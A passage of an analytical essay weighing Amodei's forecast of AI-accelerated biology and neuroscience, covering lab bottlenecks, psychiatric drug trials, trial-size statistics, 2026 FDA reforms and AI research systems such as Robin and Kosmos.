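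This last point is fair for a model that simulates cells, because it can only learn from measurements. It applies less to the virtual biologist, which could decide what to measure next and help invent the instrument. McCarty also expects AI to help remove the bottlenecks sooner, and he differs from Amodei mainly about the order of events. He thinks researchers first need faster experiments and better measurements to make more capable AI possible, while Amodei assumes the capable AI from the start.

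Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, gives an example that is harder to answer. One of his laboratory's projects kept failing, and his team needed six months to discover that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket in a cell-culture well and interfering with a reaction. He argues that a robot would have to notice an oily film that shouldn't be there, and that until robots can do this, people will stay closely involved.

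A faster thinker would have seen the same failed results and might have suspected the same wrong causes. It could have tested many possible causes at once, but that would have helped only if the gasket was among them, and experimental protocols don't mention gaskets. Better cameras and sensors would help with this fault, but a laboratory contains many other facts that nobody has recorded, and an AI that works through a computer knows only what people or instruments report to it.

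Automation has made the most progress on standard work. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a system that ran more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures in two months, about 600 a day, and cut the cost of making a protein by around 40 per cent against an earlier benchmark. For experiments of this type, that is a good answer to the complaint that experiments are slow. But the system was improving a known recipe, which is very different from noticing that a bacterial defence system could be used to edit genes. In a comment in *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, a biologist says that laboratories readily outsource sequencing, but that work that depends on growing tissue is "still a ways off" from automation. Rodriques's gasket example, which involved a cell culture, is closer to the second kind of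 work.

### More papers without more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI could slow science down. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but measured progress stayed constant or slowed. They suspect that the growth in papers is partly the reason. Scientists can read only so much, so they rely on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which discourages projects that might take years and produce one paper. If this is right, AI that makes papers easier to write would make the problem worse.

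They also expect more errors. Even before chatbots, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and reviewers rarely check the code behind a result.

One reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing AI like the models of mid-2025, which scientists use as a tool, while Amodei is forecasting something very different. A virtual biologist would not need tenure, and because it could read every paper, check the code and repeat the analysis, a shortage of human attention would matter much less.

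This reply works only if the AI also decides which results deserve a follow-up. If AI systems produced ten times as many promising findings but human editors, funders and heads of laboratories still chose which ones got laboratory time, they would have a tenth as much attention for each finding. People in these roles overlooked CRISPR when they had far less to read. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker similarly argues against Amodei that faster discovery depends on institutions as well as intelligence. Letting AI choose would remove the bottleneck, but it would also give AI much of the authority that funders and journals now hold.

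Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own, so they don't share the common view that science is slowing because the easy discoveries are gone. On this question they are closer to Amodei than to the pessimists.

### Which premises carry the tenfold figure

The claims about repeat discoverers and small projects support the idea that talent helps, but they are as consistent with a doubling of the rate of discovery as with a tenfold increase. The size of the increase depends mainly on how many discoveries are ready to be made and how many of them scientists could pursue at once.

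The history of delays gives a rough way to estimate the first of these. If discoveries become possible at a steady rate, and people make them at the same rate after some delay, then:

discoveries waiting = discoveries per year × average delay in years

If one major discovery becomes possible each year and is made seven years later, as in the estimate for CRISPR, about seven are waiting to be made at any time. If all 25 years of the CRISPR story count as avoidable delay, 25 are waiting. An AI that made ten a year, while one more became possible each year, would use up the seven in less than a year and the 25 in less than three. After that it would have to wait for new discoveries to become possible, as Mojica waited for the databases to grow.

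Amodei's "hundreds" could still be right. The calculation measures delays only for discoveries that somebody eventually makes, so it misses those that nobody would have thought of for centuries. New tools could also make further discoveries possible much faster. But building and testing those tools takes experiments, so all of McCarty's and Rodriques's objections would apply to a tenfold rate that lasted ten years, though they mostly wouldn't apply to a burst in the first year or two.

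It also matters that the discoveries are independent, because hundreds of possible discoveries would be of little use if most of them had to wait for a few others. And ten times as many major discoveries would mean much less than ten times the progress unless the rest of biology follows from them.

For all three claims, Amodei relies mostly on his own judgement as someone who has worked in biology. His experience gives that judgement some weight, but another biologist with the same experience could reasonably guess that the rate would triple, in which case 5 to 10 years would bring 15 to 30 years of progress.

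## Whether the argument carries over to neuroscience

Amodei thinks neuroscience, like biology, advances through a few discoveries, mostly tools for measuring neurons or changing what they do. He expects AI to speed up these discoveries as much as those in biology, and "for the same reasons". Besides optogenetics, he names CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a microscope can show finer detail.

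His forecast that most mental illness could be cured or prevented also relies on a guess that human scientists would get there within about 100 years without AI. A tenfold speedup would cut that to about ten years. He says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease and that his own work in neuroscience was building probes to study small groups of neurons. The forecast also covers milder problems, such as poor focus or a quick temper. It does not include copying a human mind into a computer, which he thinks is almost certainly possible in principle but probably not within the forecast's 5 to 10 years.

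### Four routes to treating mental illness

Amodei expects progress along four routes. The most familiar is molecular biology, chemistry and genetics, where AI would invent drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers and help find the genes behind mental illness. He thinks embryo screening could probably prevent most of these illnesses. But many genes contribute to each one, so parents might unknowingly select against good traits linked to the same genes.

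Another route is to record and change the activity of large numbers of individual neurons. Optogenetics can do both in live animals. Researchers have also proposed "molecular ticker tapes", molecules that would record a neuron's firing to be read later.

Computational neuroscience, the third route, builds mathematical models of the brain. Amodei suspects that most mental illness combines a biochemical fault with a fault in how the whole network behaves, and models might reveal the network fault. A computational psychiatrist interviewed by Brown University (2024) is also hopeful, because models can connect findings in animals with findings in people.

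The last route is behavioural, through new therapies, help with following existing ones, and an "AI coach". It needs no laboratory, so it could probably start soonest. The psychiatrist's group at Brown is building SOMA, software for people with chronic pain that learns which interventions suit each user. About 40 per cent of people with chronic pain typically also have depression. Such programs are hard to test because patients know whether they are getting the coaching, and their hopes alone may make them feel better.

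### What artificial networks reveal about brains

Amodei's argument about neuroscience, unlike his argument about biology, also assumes that research on AI will itself help to explain the brain. Interpretability researchers study what the parts of a trained network compute. Real neurons differ from artificial ones in many ways, for instance by sending timed electrical spikes, but Amodei strongly suspects that such details won't matter for most of the interesting questions about circuits.

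His example is a mechanism that researchers found in AI systems and then "rediscovered" in mice. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and Chris Olah reported the AI finding in a 2021 article, which Dynamically Typed's *Distill* summarises. They found artificial neurons that respond where a coarse pattern meets a fine one. In a photograph, this often happens at the edge of an object, such as a sharply focused bird against a blurred background.

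Amodei cited the mouse half as a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023). *Nature Neuroscience* published the final version in February 2026 as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. Overnight they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to design 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the response to the neuron's best image. When the same mice saw these images the next day, the neurons reached 75 per cent on average.

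Many neurons respond to a patch of the scene that has two parts. One part must contain a fixed pattern, usually a coarse one, while the other can contain almost any piece of a finer texture. In a press release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says that an animal needs such signals to separate an object from its background.

"Rediscovered" is a little strong, since Ding and colleagues write only that the property "closely parallels" the AI detectors. Still, the resemblance seems to be real rather than a product of the AI model they used to study the neurons. The neurons themselves responded much as predicted, and the two-part structure also appeared in electrode recordings.

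It is less clear whether AI research can lead brain research, because in other cases the brain finding came first. Fortune (2021) reported that OpenAI had found artificial neurons tied to single concepts, similar to a finding from a 2005 brain study. Brown University's *Carney researchers show that large language models can reproduce mechanisms* describes language models that reproduce something already known from the human brain. These parallels are a reason to use artificial networks as models of the brain. A better test of Amodei's premise would be to predict a mechanism from an AI system and then look for it in a brain. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, written by a neuroscientist, agrees with him that interpretability methods could contribute much to the study of brains, and calls this potential underappreciated.

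Amodei's second lesson from AI is that simple goals and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour. He thinks neuroscientists should therefore pay more attention to what the brain is trying to learn and less to the details of the resulting computations. This is in some tension with his hopes for interpretability, which studies the same kind of details in AI models.

Neuroscientists also have to find out what the brain's goals are. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents the view of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part and a mostly hardwired part that supplies goals and rewards. If he is right, an illness such as addiction could depend heavily on the hardwired part. Engineers choose the training goals of an artificial network, so researchers can't learn which goals evolved in the brain by studying the network.

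### How much of the work could run in software

Experiments on artificial networks don't have to wait for living tissue, so an autonomous AI could run them from start to finish. In the mouse study, Ding and colleagues ran more than 41 million pieces of photographs through their model and found that only about one in 17,000 excited a given neuron as strongly as the designed images were meant to. Showing them all to a mouse instead, at the original experiment's pace, would have taken about 14 months without a break. They built the model from recordings made during only about 90 minutes of pictures.

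But the model contains only what those recordings captured. The typical correlation between its predictions and the neurons' responses was 0.71, where 1 is the highest possible given the noise in the responses. Squaring 0.71 gives about a half, so the model misses roughly half of the variation that a perfect one would predict. To learn more about the rest, or about a different brain region or a sick animal, researchers would probably have to record from more mice.

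Faster computing would shorten that cycle only a little. The experiment took two days, with the training in between, so with instant training it might fit into one. Neither figure includes the time needed to breed and operate on the mice.

Brain maps also allow research that needs no new animals. The same study used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 mouse neurons with electron-microscope images of their connections. The researchers wanted to test an idea from the 1960s that neurons which tolerate more variation in an image get their input from neurons which tolerate less. Only 19 of the neurons that send signals had good enough data on both activity and wiring. Those 19 formed 706 connected pairs with 570 other neurons.

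The receiving neurons scored 0.16 higher than the senders on a scale where simulated cells with no tolerance score 0 and fully tolerant ones score 1. The difference was 0.14 for pairs that passed close to each other without connecting. This fits the old idea, but the gap between those two differences is small and only just statistically significant. Researchers are still correcting the map's wiring, and an AI that did this reliably could make many more neurons usable without another experiment. Ding and colleagues leave open how several inputs combine to produce a two-part response and whether the results hold in primates. They also studied healthy mice looking at pictures, so their work is far from explaining depression.

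### Symptoms, animals and living brains

Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia or depression from what patients say and do, because no blood test or scan can confirm either. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Karl Deisseroth, a psychiatrist who helped invent optogenetics, says his field always debates where order ends and disorder begins. Two people with the same diagnosis may have different things wrong with them. If a drug improved symptoms by 20 points in 30 per cent of patients and did nothing for the others, the average benefit would be only 6 points, and researchers might abandon a drug that some patients badly needed. An AI might be very good at finding such groups, but only if somebody had measured what sets them apart.

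Animals are a poor substitute for patients. A mouse can't report that it hears voices, so researchers measure things like how restless it becomes after a stimulant. They often judge such tests by whether existing drugs pass them, which favours new drugs that resemble the old ones. Monosov, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *Ethological computational psychiatry* (2024) that much neuroscience research covers tightly controlled behaviour over seconds or hours, whereas many mental illnesses develop over much longer periods. More copies of an AI could follow more patients, but tracking one patient's moods for a year would still take a year.

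Living human brains are also very hard to measure. The mice in the visual experiment carried an added gene that made their neurons glow when active, and each had a four-millimetre opening in its skull. Few patients would agree to either. Ordinary brain scans are safe, but they measure blood flow and average over many thousands of neurons. Amodei expects quick progress once good tools exist for use in living humans, so a large part of his forecast depends on AI inventing those tools early.

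Some causes of psychiatric conditions may lie outside the patient's brain. In *Advancing Neuroscientific Understanding of Brain-Behavior Relationship*, a conversation with the neuroscientist Nicole Rust that was not about Amodei's essay, Aftab recalls that his psychiatric training was mostly about finding the neurotransmitter or circuit behind each condition. He later discovered work that treats the mind as a product of interactions between parts of the brain, the environment and other people's brains. Amodei's idea of a fault in the whole network is closer to this view than to the one Aftab was taught, but even a recording of every neuron would leave out the patient's surroundings.

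### Two drugs for schizophrenia

Two recent drugs show how these problems combine. In September 2024 American regulators approved xanomeline-trospium, sold as Cobenfy, for schizophrenia. Less than two months later AbbVie announced that an expected competitor, emraclidine, had failed two trials. Both drugs act on muscarinic receptors, which respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Xanomeline activates two types, M1 and M4, while trospium blocks the receptors outside the brain to limit side effects. Emraclidine targets only M4 and strengthens its response to acetylcholine rather than activating it directly.

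Emraclidine had looked promising. According to MedPath, patients in an early trial improved significantly more than those on placebo, without the weight gain and movement problems that existing drugs cause. AbbVie agreed to buy the drug's developer for $8.7 billion, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *AbbVie’s schizophrenia candidate fails in two phase 2 trials* (2024).

In the later trials, interviewers scored patients after six weeks on a 30-symptom scale. HCPLive reports that the placebo groups improved by 13.5 points in one trial and 16.1 in the other. If patients on a drug had improved by 20 points, the drug would have looked 6.5 points better than placebo in the first trial but only 3.9 in the second.

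Nobody knows for certain why emraclidine failed. MedPath's *Emraclidine for Schizophrenia Fails to Meet Primary Endpoints* includes a comment that M1 may matter, though this has not been established. Activating a receptor directly may also work better than strengthening its response, or large placebo responses may have hidden a modest benefit.

Trials of two other drugs haven't settled the question. Citeline's *Neurocrine's Phase II Results In Schizophrenia Mixed* describes a drug that directly activates only M4. The drug showed some benefit, which counts against the idea that M1 is essential, but the placebo response was high and larger doses worked no better. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported in July that a drug that activates both M1 and M4 had a positive trial. We would expect that result if M1 matters, but also if direct activation matters.

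A virtual biologist could have listed all these explanations before the trials began, and might have designed a better comparison of the drugs. But it could hardly have known which explanation was right, because that depended on patient results that didn't yet exist.

Xanomeline's own history is more favorable to Amodei's argument. Eli Lilly tested the drug for Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s and saw signs that it reduced psychotic symptoms, but its side effects were too severe. Much of the solution was to add trospium, an existing bladder drug, and a cleverer researcher could plausibly have thought of this years earlier.

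### How fast psychiatry was moving without AI

Amodei could be right about the tenfold speedup but wrong about mental illness if human scientists were not on course to cure most of it within a century. He can cite decades of falling death rates for cancer, but he gives no similar trend for mental illness.

The record in schizophrenia isn't encouraging. The first effective antipsychotic, chlorpromazine, arrived in the 1950s and acts on dopamine receptors. So does every other drug approved for the illness before Cobenfy, the first new type in about 70 years. At ten times that pace, a new type would arrive roughly every seven years, so Amodei's 5 to 10 years would bring one or two, not necessarily cures.

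This may be too pessimistic, because researchers have found more new kinds of treatment for depression, and better tools could have sped up progress even without AI. But the forecast depends heavily on the guess about how long people would have needed without AI. If they would have taken 300 years to cure most mental illness instead of 100, it would take 30 years with the same tenfold speedup.

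## Whether clinical trials would hold back the results

Even if AI designed a cure for schizophrenia in an afternoon, doctors couldn't prescribe it until researchers had tested it in people and a regulator had approved it. Amodei accepts that testing and approval take time, but he thinks the delay could shrink to about a year per drug.

### The stages of a trial

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug in people first files an Investigational New Drug (IND) application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An ethics board also reviews the trial plan. The drug then usually goes through three phases of testing and a final review.

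| Stage | Main question | Typical number of people | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years |
| Phase III | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? | 300 to 3,000, sometimes many more | One to four years |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 10 to 12 months |

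These figures vary a lot between diseases, and companies also lose time between the phases. Taking a drug from idea to pharmacy usually takes 10 to 15 years in total, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026).

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo puts the success rate at about 10 per cent for drugs that enter trials and 57.8 per cent for those in Phase III. So of every 100 drugs that enter trials, about 17 reach Phase III and seven of those fail there, ignoring the few that regulators reject.

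If AI raised the overall success rate from 10 to 50 per cent, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, but each successful drug would still take as long as before.

### Amodei's argument for a year per drug

In his 2024 essay, Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on the drugs being tested. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, and he says Alzheimer's drugs are similar. Researchers need huge trials to detect such small benefits. Regulators must then weigh them against the side effects, which he thinks they generally aren't good at.

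A drug that works very well gets through trials and approval much faster, partly because regulators have an accelerated track for such drugs. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which were approved in nine months, though he thinks it should have taken about two. He concludes that a delay of about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast if many drugs are in trials at once and each problem needs only "a few tries". AI might also reduce the number of tries by developing animal models, cell models or simulations that better predict what will happen in people.

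The COVID-19 vaccines are a less typical example than Amodei suggests. They received emergency authorisation after nine months, and the first full American approval came in August 2021. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases, yet the trial needed more than 43,000 volunteers, because few people catch even a pandemic virus in any two-month period. Governments had also promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The strong effect helped speed up development, but so did money, urgency and the rapid spread of the disease.

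Amodei returned to the subject in his February 2026 interview with Patel, who had asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses was so close. Amodei answered partly that a cure earns nothing until someone has manufactured it, gotten it through regulators and distributed it. He noted that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio still exists after 50 years of vaccination.

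Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that he had made that point in his essay, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose that they took a year. Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but in the transcript it is Patel's. The error hardly affects her criticism, because Amodei's essay gives nearly the same number.

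Later in the interview, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could review them, so that the pipeline "will get jammed up". He argued that much of the regulatory process dates from a time when drugs barely worked, and may be unnecessary for drugs whose safety and benefits are "really crisp and clear".

### What a stronger drug changes in a trial

Statisticians measure the strength of a drug by its effect size, d, which is the difference between the average results of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a trial needs roughly this many people:

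patients per group = 16/d²

The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of success. Doubling the effect cuts the trial to a quarter of its size. This supports Amodei's argument, and larger effects would also ease the bottleneck he fears. If effect sizes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, researchers could test ten times as many drugs with only 2.5 times as many patients.

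Small trials are bad at finding rare harms, however. If a side effect strikes a share p of patients, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible when nobody in the trial has been harmed:

highest plausible rate = 3/n

| Effect size d | Patients per group to show the benefit | Highest plausible rate of an unseen side effect |
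|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 12% |

Only the people who take the drug count towards n, the sample size for estimating how often it causes harm. Even if 300 people took it without any harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to treat about 30,000 people, however well the drug worked.

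How much this matters depends on who will take the drug. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept a 12 per cent risk of an unknown side effect, but a healthy 50-year-old offered a pill to prevent Alzheimer's probably wouldn't. Several of Amodei's boldest predictions, including the doubling of the human lifespan, involve treating people who aren't yet ill, so the drugs would need large trials even if they worked very well.

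A stronger effect doesn't shorten trials for slow diseases either. Suppose 2 per cent of untreated people develop a disease each year. A one-year trial would need about 2,400 people per group to show that a drug halves this rate. If the drug prevented 90 per cent of cases, the trial would need only about 540 per group, but it would still take a year. If the disease begins 15 years before its first symptoms, a one-year trial might show no benefit. Enrolling more people can make up for some of the lost time, but a one-year trial can't measure a drug's effects after ten years.

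### Teslo's objections

Teslo argues that better drug design raises a drug's chance of success but does not speed up its trial. A company still has to recruit perhaps 1,000 patients at ten sites, ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals and satisfy unclear regulations.

Her main example is osteoporosis. Tests on rats whose ovaries have been removed predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7 per cent of these drugs succeed in Phase III. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are infrequent and unpredictable, so these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Companies could be fairly confident that their drugs would work and still decide that proving it would cost too much.

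This is good evidence that a high chance of success doesn't make trials short. But Amodei's argument is about the size of the benefit, and a drug can be almost certain to work yet only slightly better than existing ones. Researchers could use far fewer patients to test a drug that prevented nearly all fractures. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she says this is no general solution. The statistics support her view for slow diseases and for drugs that healthy people would take for years.

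Slow trials also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted a surrogate endpoint in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. (A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as bone density, that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as fractures.) The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent. So an AI equally good at designing drugs for cancer and ageing would probably still deliver the cancer drugs first.

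Teslo's other objection is that most AI systems for drug development learn from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict reliably what a drug will do in patients, these systems would need much more patient data, which comes from trials. She therefore wants many more small, early trials, which can finish quickly and which researchers run mainly to learn how a drug behaves in the body.

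### Whether the objections apply to powerful AI

A commenter on the critique at Asimov Press thinks Teslo has the wrong kind of AI in mind. In the commenter's view, an AI as capable as the best researchers would need no more data than they do, and it might find faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. If it could be 99 per cent certain that a cure would work in people, trials might take only a couple of years. And if every patient in a trial were perfectly healthy after a few months, nobody would need a 15-year cycle of studies.

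Another comment argues that the mathematician John von Neumann would have been no better at discovering drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The reader responds that von Neumann helped invent the digital computer, which has since helped scientists discover many drugs. This is a fair point about what intelligence can do for medicine, although those benefits took decades to arrive.

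Transformer's 2026 article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that even a superintelligence couldn't simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Biologists have no equations for the body like those meteorologists use for the atmosphere, and even AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had measured over decades.

Teslo mostly describes existing AI and existing rules, and the scenario assumes neither. But regulators would still have to check whether an AI's 99 per cent certainty was justified. By the same 3/n rule, about 300 of its drugs would have to succeed in trials, with no failures, before regulators could be confident that its predictions fail less than 1 per cent of the time. For a failure rate below 10 per cent, they would need about 30. These trials could run at the same time, so this might take a few years instead of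 decades, but it would use up part of Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

In the Petrie-Flom Center article, Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer who advises American and European regulators, propose a sensible way to decide when a trial is necessary. They want the FDA to state which uncertainty each required piece of evidence is meant to resolve, and to accept any reliable method of resolving it. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, regulators can sometimes learn from laboratory comparisons nearly everything they would learn from a trial of its benefits. But they think only a clinical trial would be enough for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people.

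Epstein and Niazi's rule would help least with the most ambitious part of Amodei's forecast, because the major discoveries he hopes for would often lead to drugs with untested targets. But once the first drug of a new kind had succeeded, later drugs of that kind might need much less testing. Epstein and Niazi also want regulators to check any model used in an approval against real patients' outcomes, and to keep monitoring drugs after approval.

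### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No drug labeled "AI-discovered" had reached the market when Transformer published its article, though many were in trials. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) cites a Boston Consulting Group count of 75 drugs and vaccines from companies that use AI to speed up development.

One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says that one of the company's AI systems chose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated and optimised the molecule. The lead investigator says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

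Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* describes an earlier trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Even if all 71 patients had taken the drug, a side effect that affects 4 per cent of people could have gone undetected.

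Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the Phase III trial had taken rentosertib. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. If half of them receive the drug, the trial could detect a modest effect size of about 0.3, but could miss a side effect that occurs in nearly 2 per cent of patients.

The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase III starts if conditions are favourable, so it might come in 2029 or 2030. Each patient takes the drug for only one of those years. Recruiting patients, analysing the results and getting the drug approved would take the other two or three.

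Without that waiting, the timetable would be much closer to Amodei's. A 12-week trial, a 52-week trial and a review of one to two months would take about 16 months, plus Phase I. Three attempts in a row would take about four years, within his 5 to 10. But if Phase III and review took three and a half years for each attempt, three attempts would take more than ten years. His allowance for "a few tries" therefore depends heavily on removing delays that have little to do with how good the drug is.

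### What regulators changed in 2026

The US government tried to remove some of these delays in 2026. In February, the FDA stopped requiring two large trials as the standard evidence for approval. Under draft guidance from June, one high-quality late-stage trial with supporting evidence would be enough in many cases, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*.

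The guidance was part of Operation Trialblazer, a programme to win back early trials from countries such as China and Australia. Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials* reports that the FDA hoped to cut Phase I timelines by 6 to 12 months. Under a pilot, hospitals and other research institutions would help companies plan their first trials in people. Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* adds that companies would submit their IND applications in parts and get feedback on each as they went. The FDA launched the pilot on 15 September, as Wu (2026) reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

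Saving 12 months would shorten a 10-to-15-year path by only 7 to 10 per cent. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*, the former FDA official Harpreet Singh says most delays in early trials arise at the hospitals and clinics that run them, not at the FDA.

The FDA has had more room to speed up its own reviews. Since June 2025 it has given some companies vouchers meant to shorten the final review from 10 to 12 months to one or two. By June 2026 it had approved seven drugs under this programme, according to BioSpace. But critics complained that the selection of drugs was opaque and that senior officials interfered. Representatives of patients and industry asked the FDA to pause the programme.

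Teslo would go further and copy Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval. Researchers notify the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't repeat the scientific review. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones. The FDA's pilot still requires the agency's permission. Its 2027 budget proposal includes a faster alternative for certain Phase I trials, which would be up to Congress.

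Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for reform. Transformer quotes him as saying that regulators should be ready for treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and should avoid "excessive skepticism". It contrasts him with Teslo, who wants more and faster early trials, whereas Amodei wants less demanding trials. His proposal makes most sense for drugs with large, obvious benefits, but regulators can't tell which drugs those are until somebody has tested them in people.

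### Which delays a better drug would remove

Better drugs would do a lot about some causes of delay and almost nothing about others.

| Cause of delay | What a much better drug changes | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Failed trials | Removes many of them | More early data from patients |
| Patients needed to show a benefit | Needs far fewer | Comparing several drugs with one placebo group |
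| Patients needed to find rare harms | Very little | Approving drugs earlier and monitoring patients afterwards |
| Slow diseases | Little, unless the benefit appears early | Surrogate endpoints that regulators accept |
| Recruitment and setting up sites | Helps if the trial can be smaller | Money, simpler contracts and faster ethics review |
| Permission and final review | May qualify for a faster track | New rules or laws |

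AI could help to find surrogate endpoints, measurements that predict whether a patient will recover, but somebody has to persuade companies to share their data and the FDA to accept the result. Getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, and Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

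Accepting weaker evidence also has risks. One commenter at Asimov Press worries that companies would advertise benefits that nobody had checked. Another would accept some less effective drugs in exchange for more drugs overall. An AI could estimate how many people each policy would help or harm, but society would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

AI autonomy matters less for trials than for laboratory research. An unsupervised AI could prepare applications, choose trial sites and match patients to trials, which would save some of the two or three years that rentosertib will spend on things other than treatment. But it couldn't give itself permission to test a drug, and patients would have to take the drug for the same length of time however closely humans had supervised the AI that designed it.

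## How independently AI has done scientific research so far

Since 2025 several AI systems have done parts of the virtual biologist's job. Their developers often call them autonomous, a word that can mean anything from sorting through a database overnight to running a whole project. To compare the systems fairly, we need to know who chose the problem, how long the AI worked unattended, who ran the experiments, who checked the result, and what was new about it.

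### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse built a system called Robin to search for new treatments. *Robin* (2025) describes its work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision. After people chose the disease, Robin read the literature and proposed using drugs called ROCK inhibitors to help cells beneath the retina clear away debris. It then planned laboratory tests, analysed the results and suggested more drugs to test, the most potent of which was ripasudil.

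*Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which surveys systems of this kind, reports that Robin combines two agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. A follow-up experiment on gene activity suggested that the gene ABCA1 might be involved in the drug's effect.

People did the lab work, so Robin had to wait for them in every round. That alone wouldn't stop it from being a virtual biologist, because Amodei allows the AI to give people instructions. A bigger difference is the originality of the idea. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, and *Robin* credits the system with combining insights already in the literature. The system's contribution was to propose the drugs for the dry form because of their effect on clearing debris. This could be valuable, but it is a new use for a known type of drug, and the evidence so far comes from cells.

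Kosmos works for longer without a person but does no laboratory work. A user gives the system a dataset and a broad objective, and it then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Its agents share a running record of their findings, which keeps them working towards the same objective.

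Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4 per cent of them accurate. The figure was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for statements that interpreted the findings. If a conclusion depended on three statements, each with an independent 79.4 per cent chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time. Scientists can find the mistakes by checking the code or paper that Kosmos cites for each statement, but this takes time.

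Collaborators estimated that one full run did the equivalent of six months of their own research. If six months is about 1,000 working hours, Kosmos was around 83 times faster, which is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100. But the estimate is the impression of people who worked with the developers, and it covers only the analysis of existing data. Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries. They count four as new, and the other three reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs.

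Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on its Gemini models, mainly generates hypotheses. *Model Discovery Agent* reports that Co-Scientist's successes include finding existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, which tests on cells then supported. The Virtual Lab, with its AI "Principal Investigator", designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and experiments also supported the designs. In both cases, as with Robin, humans still had to test the software's ideas in a laboratory.

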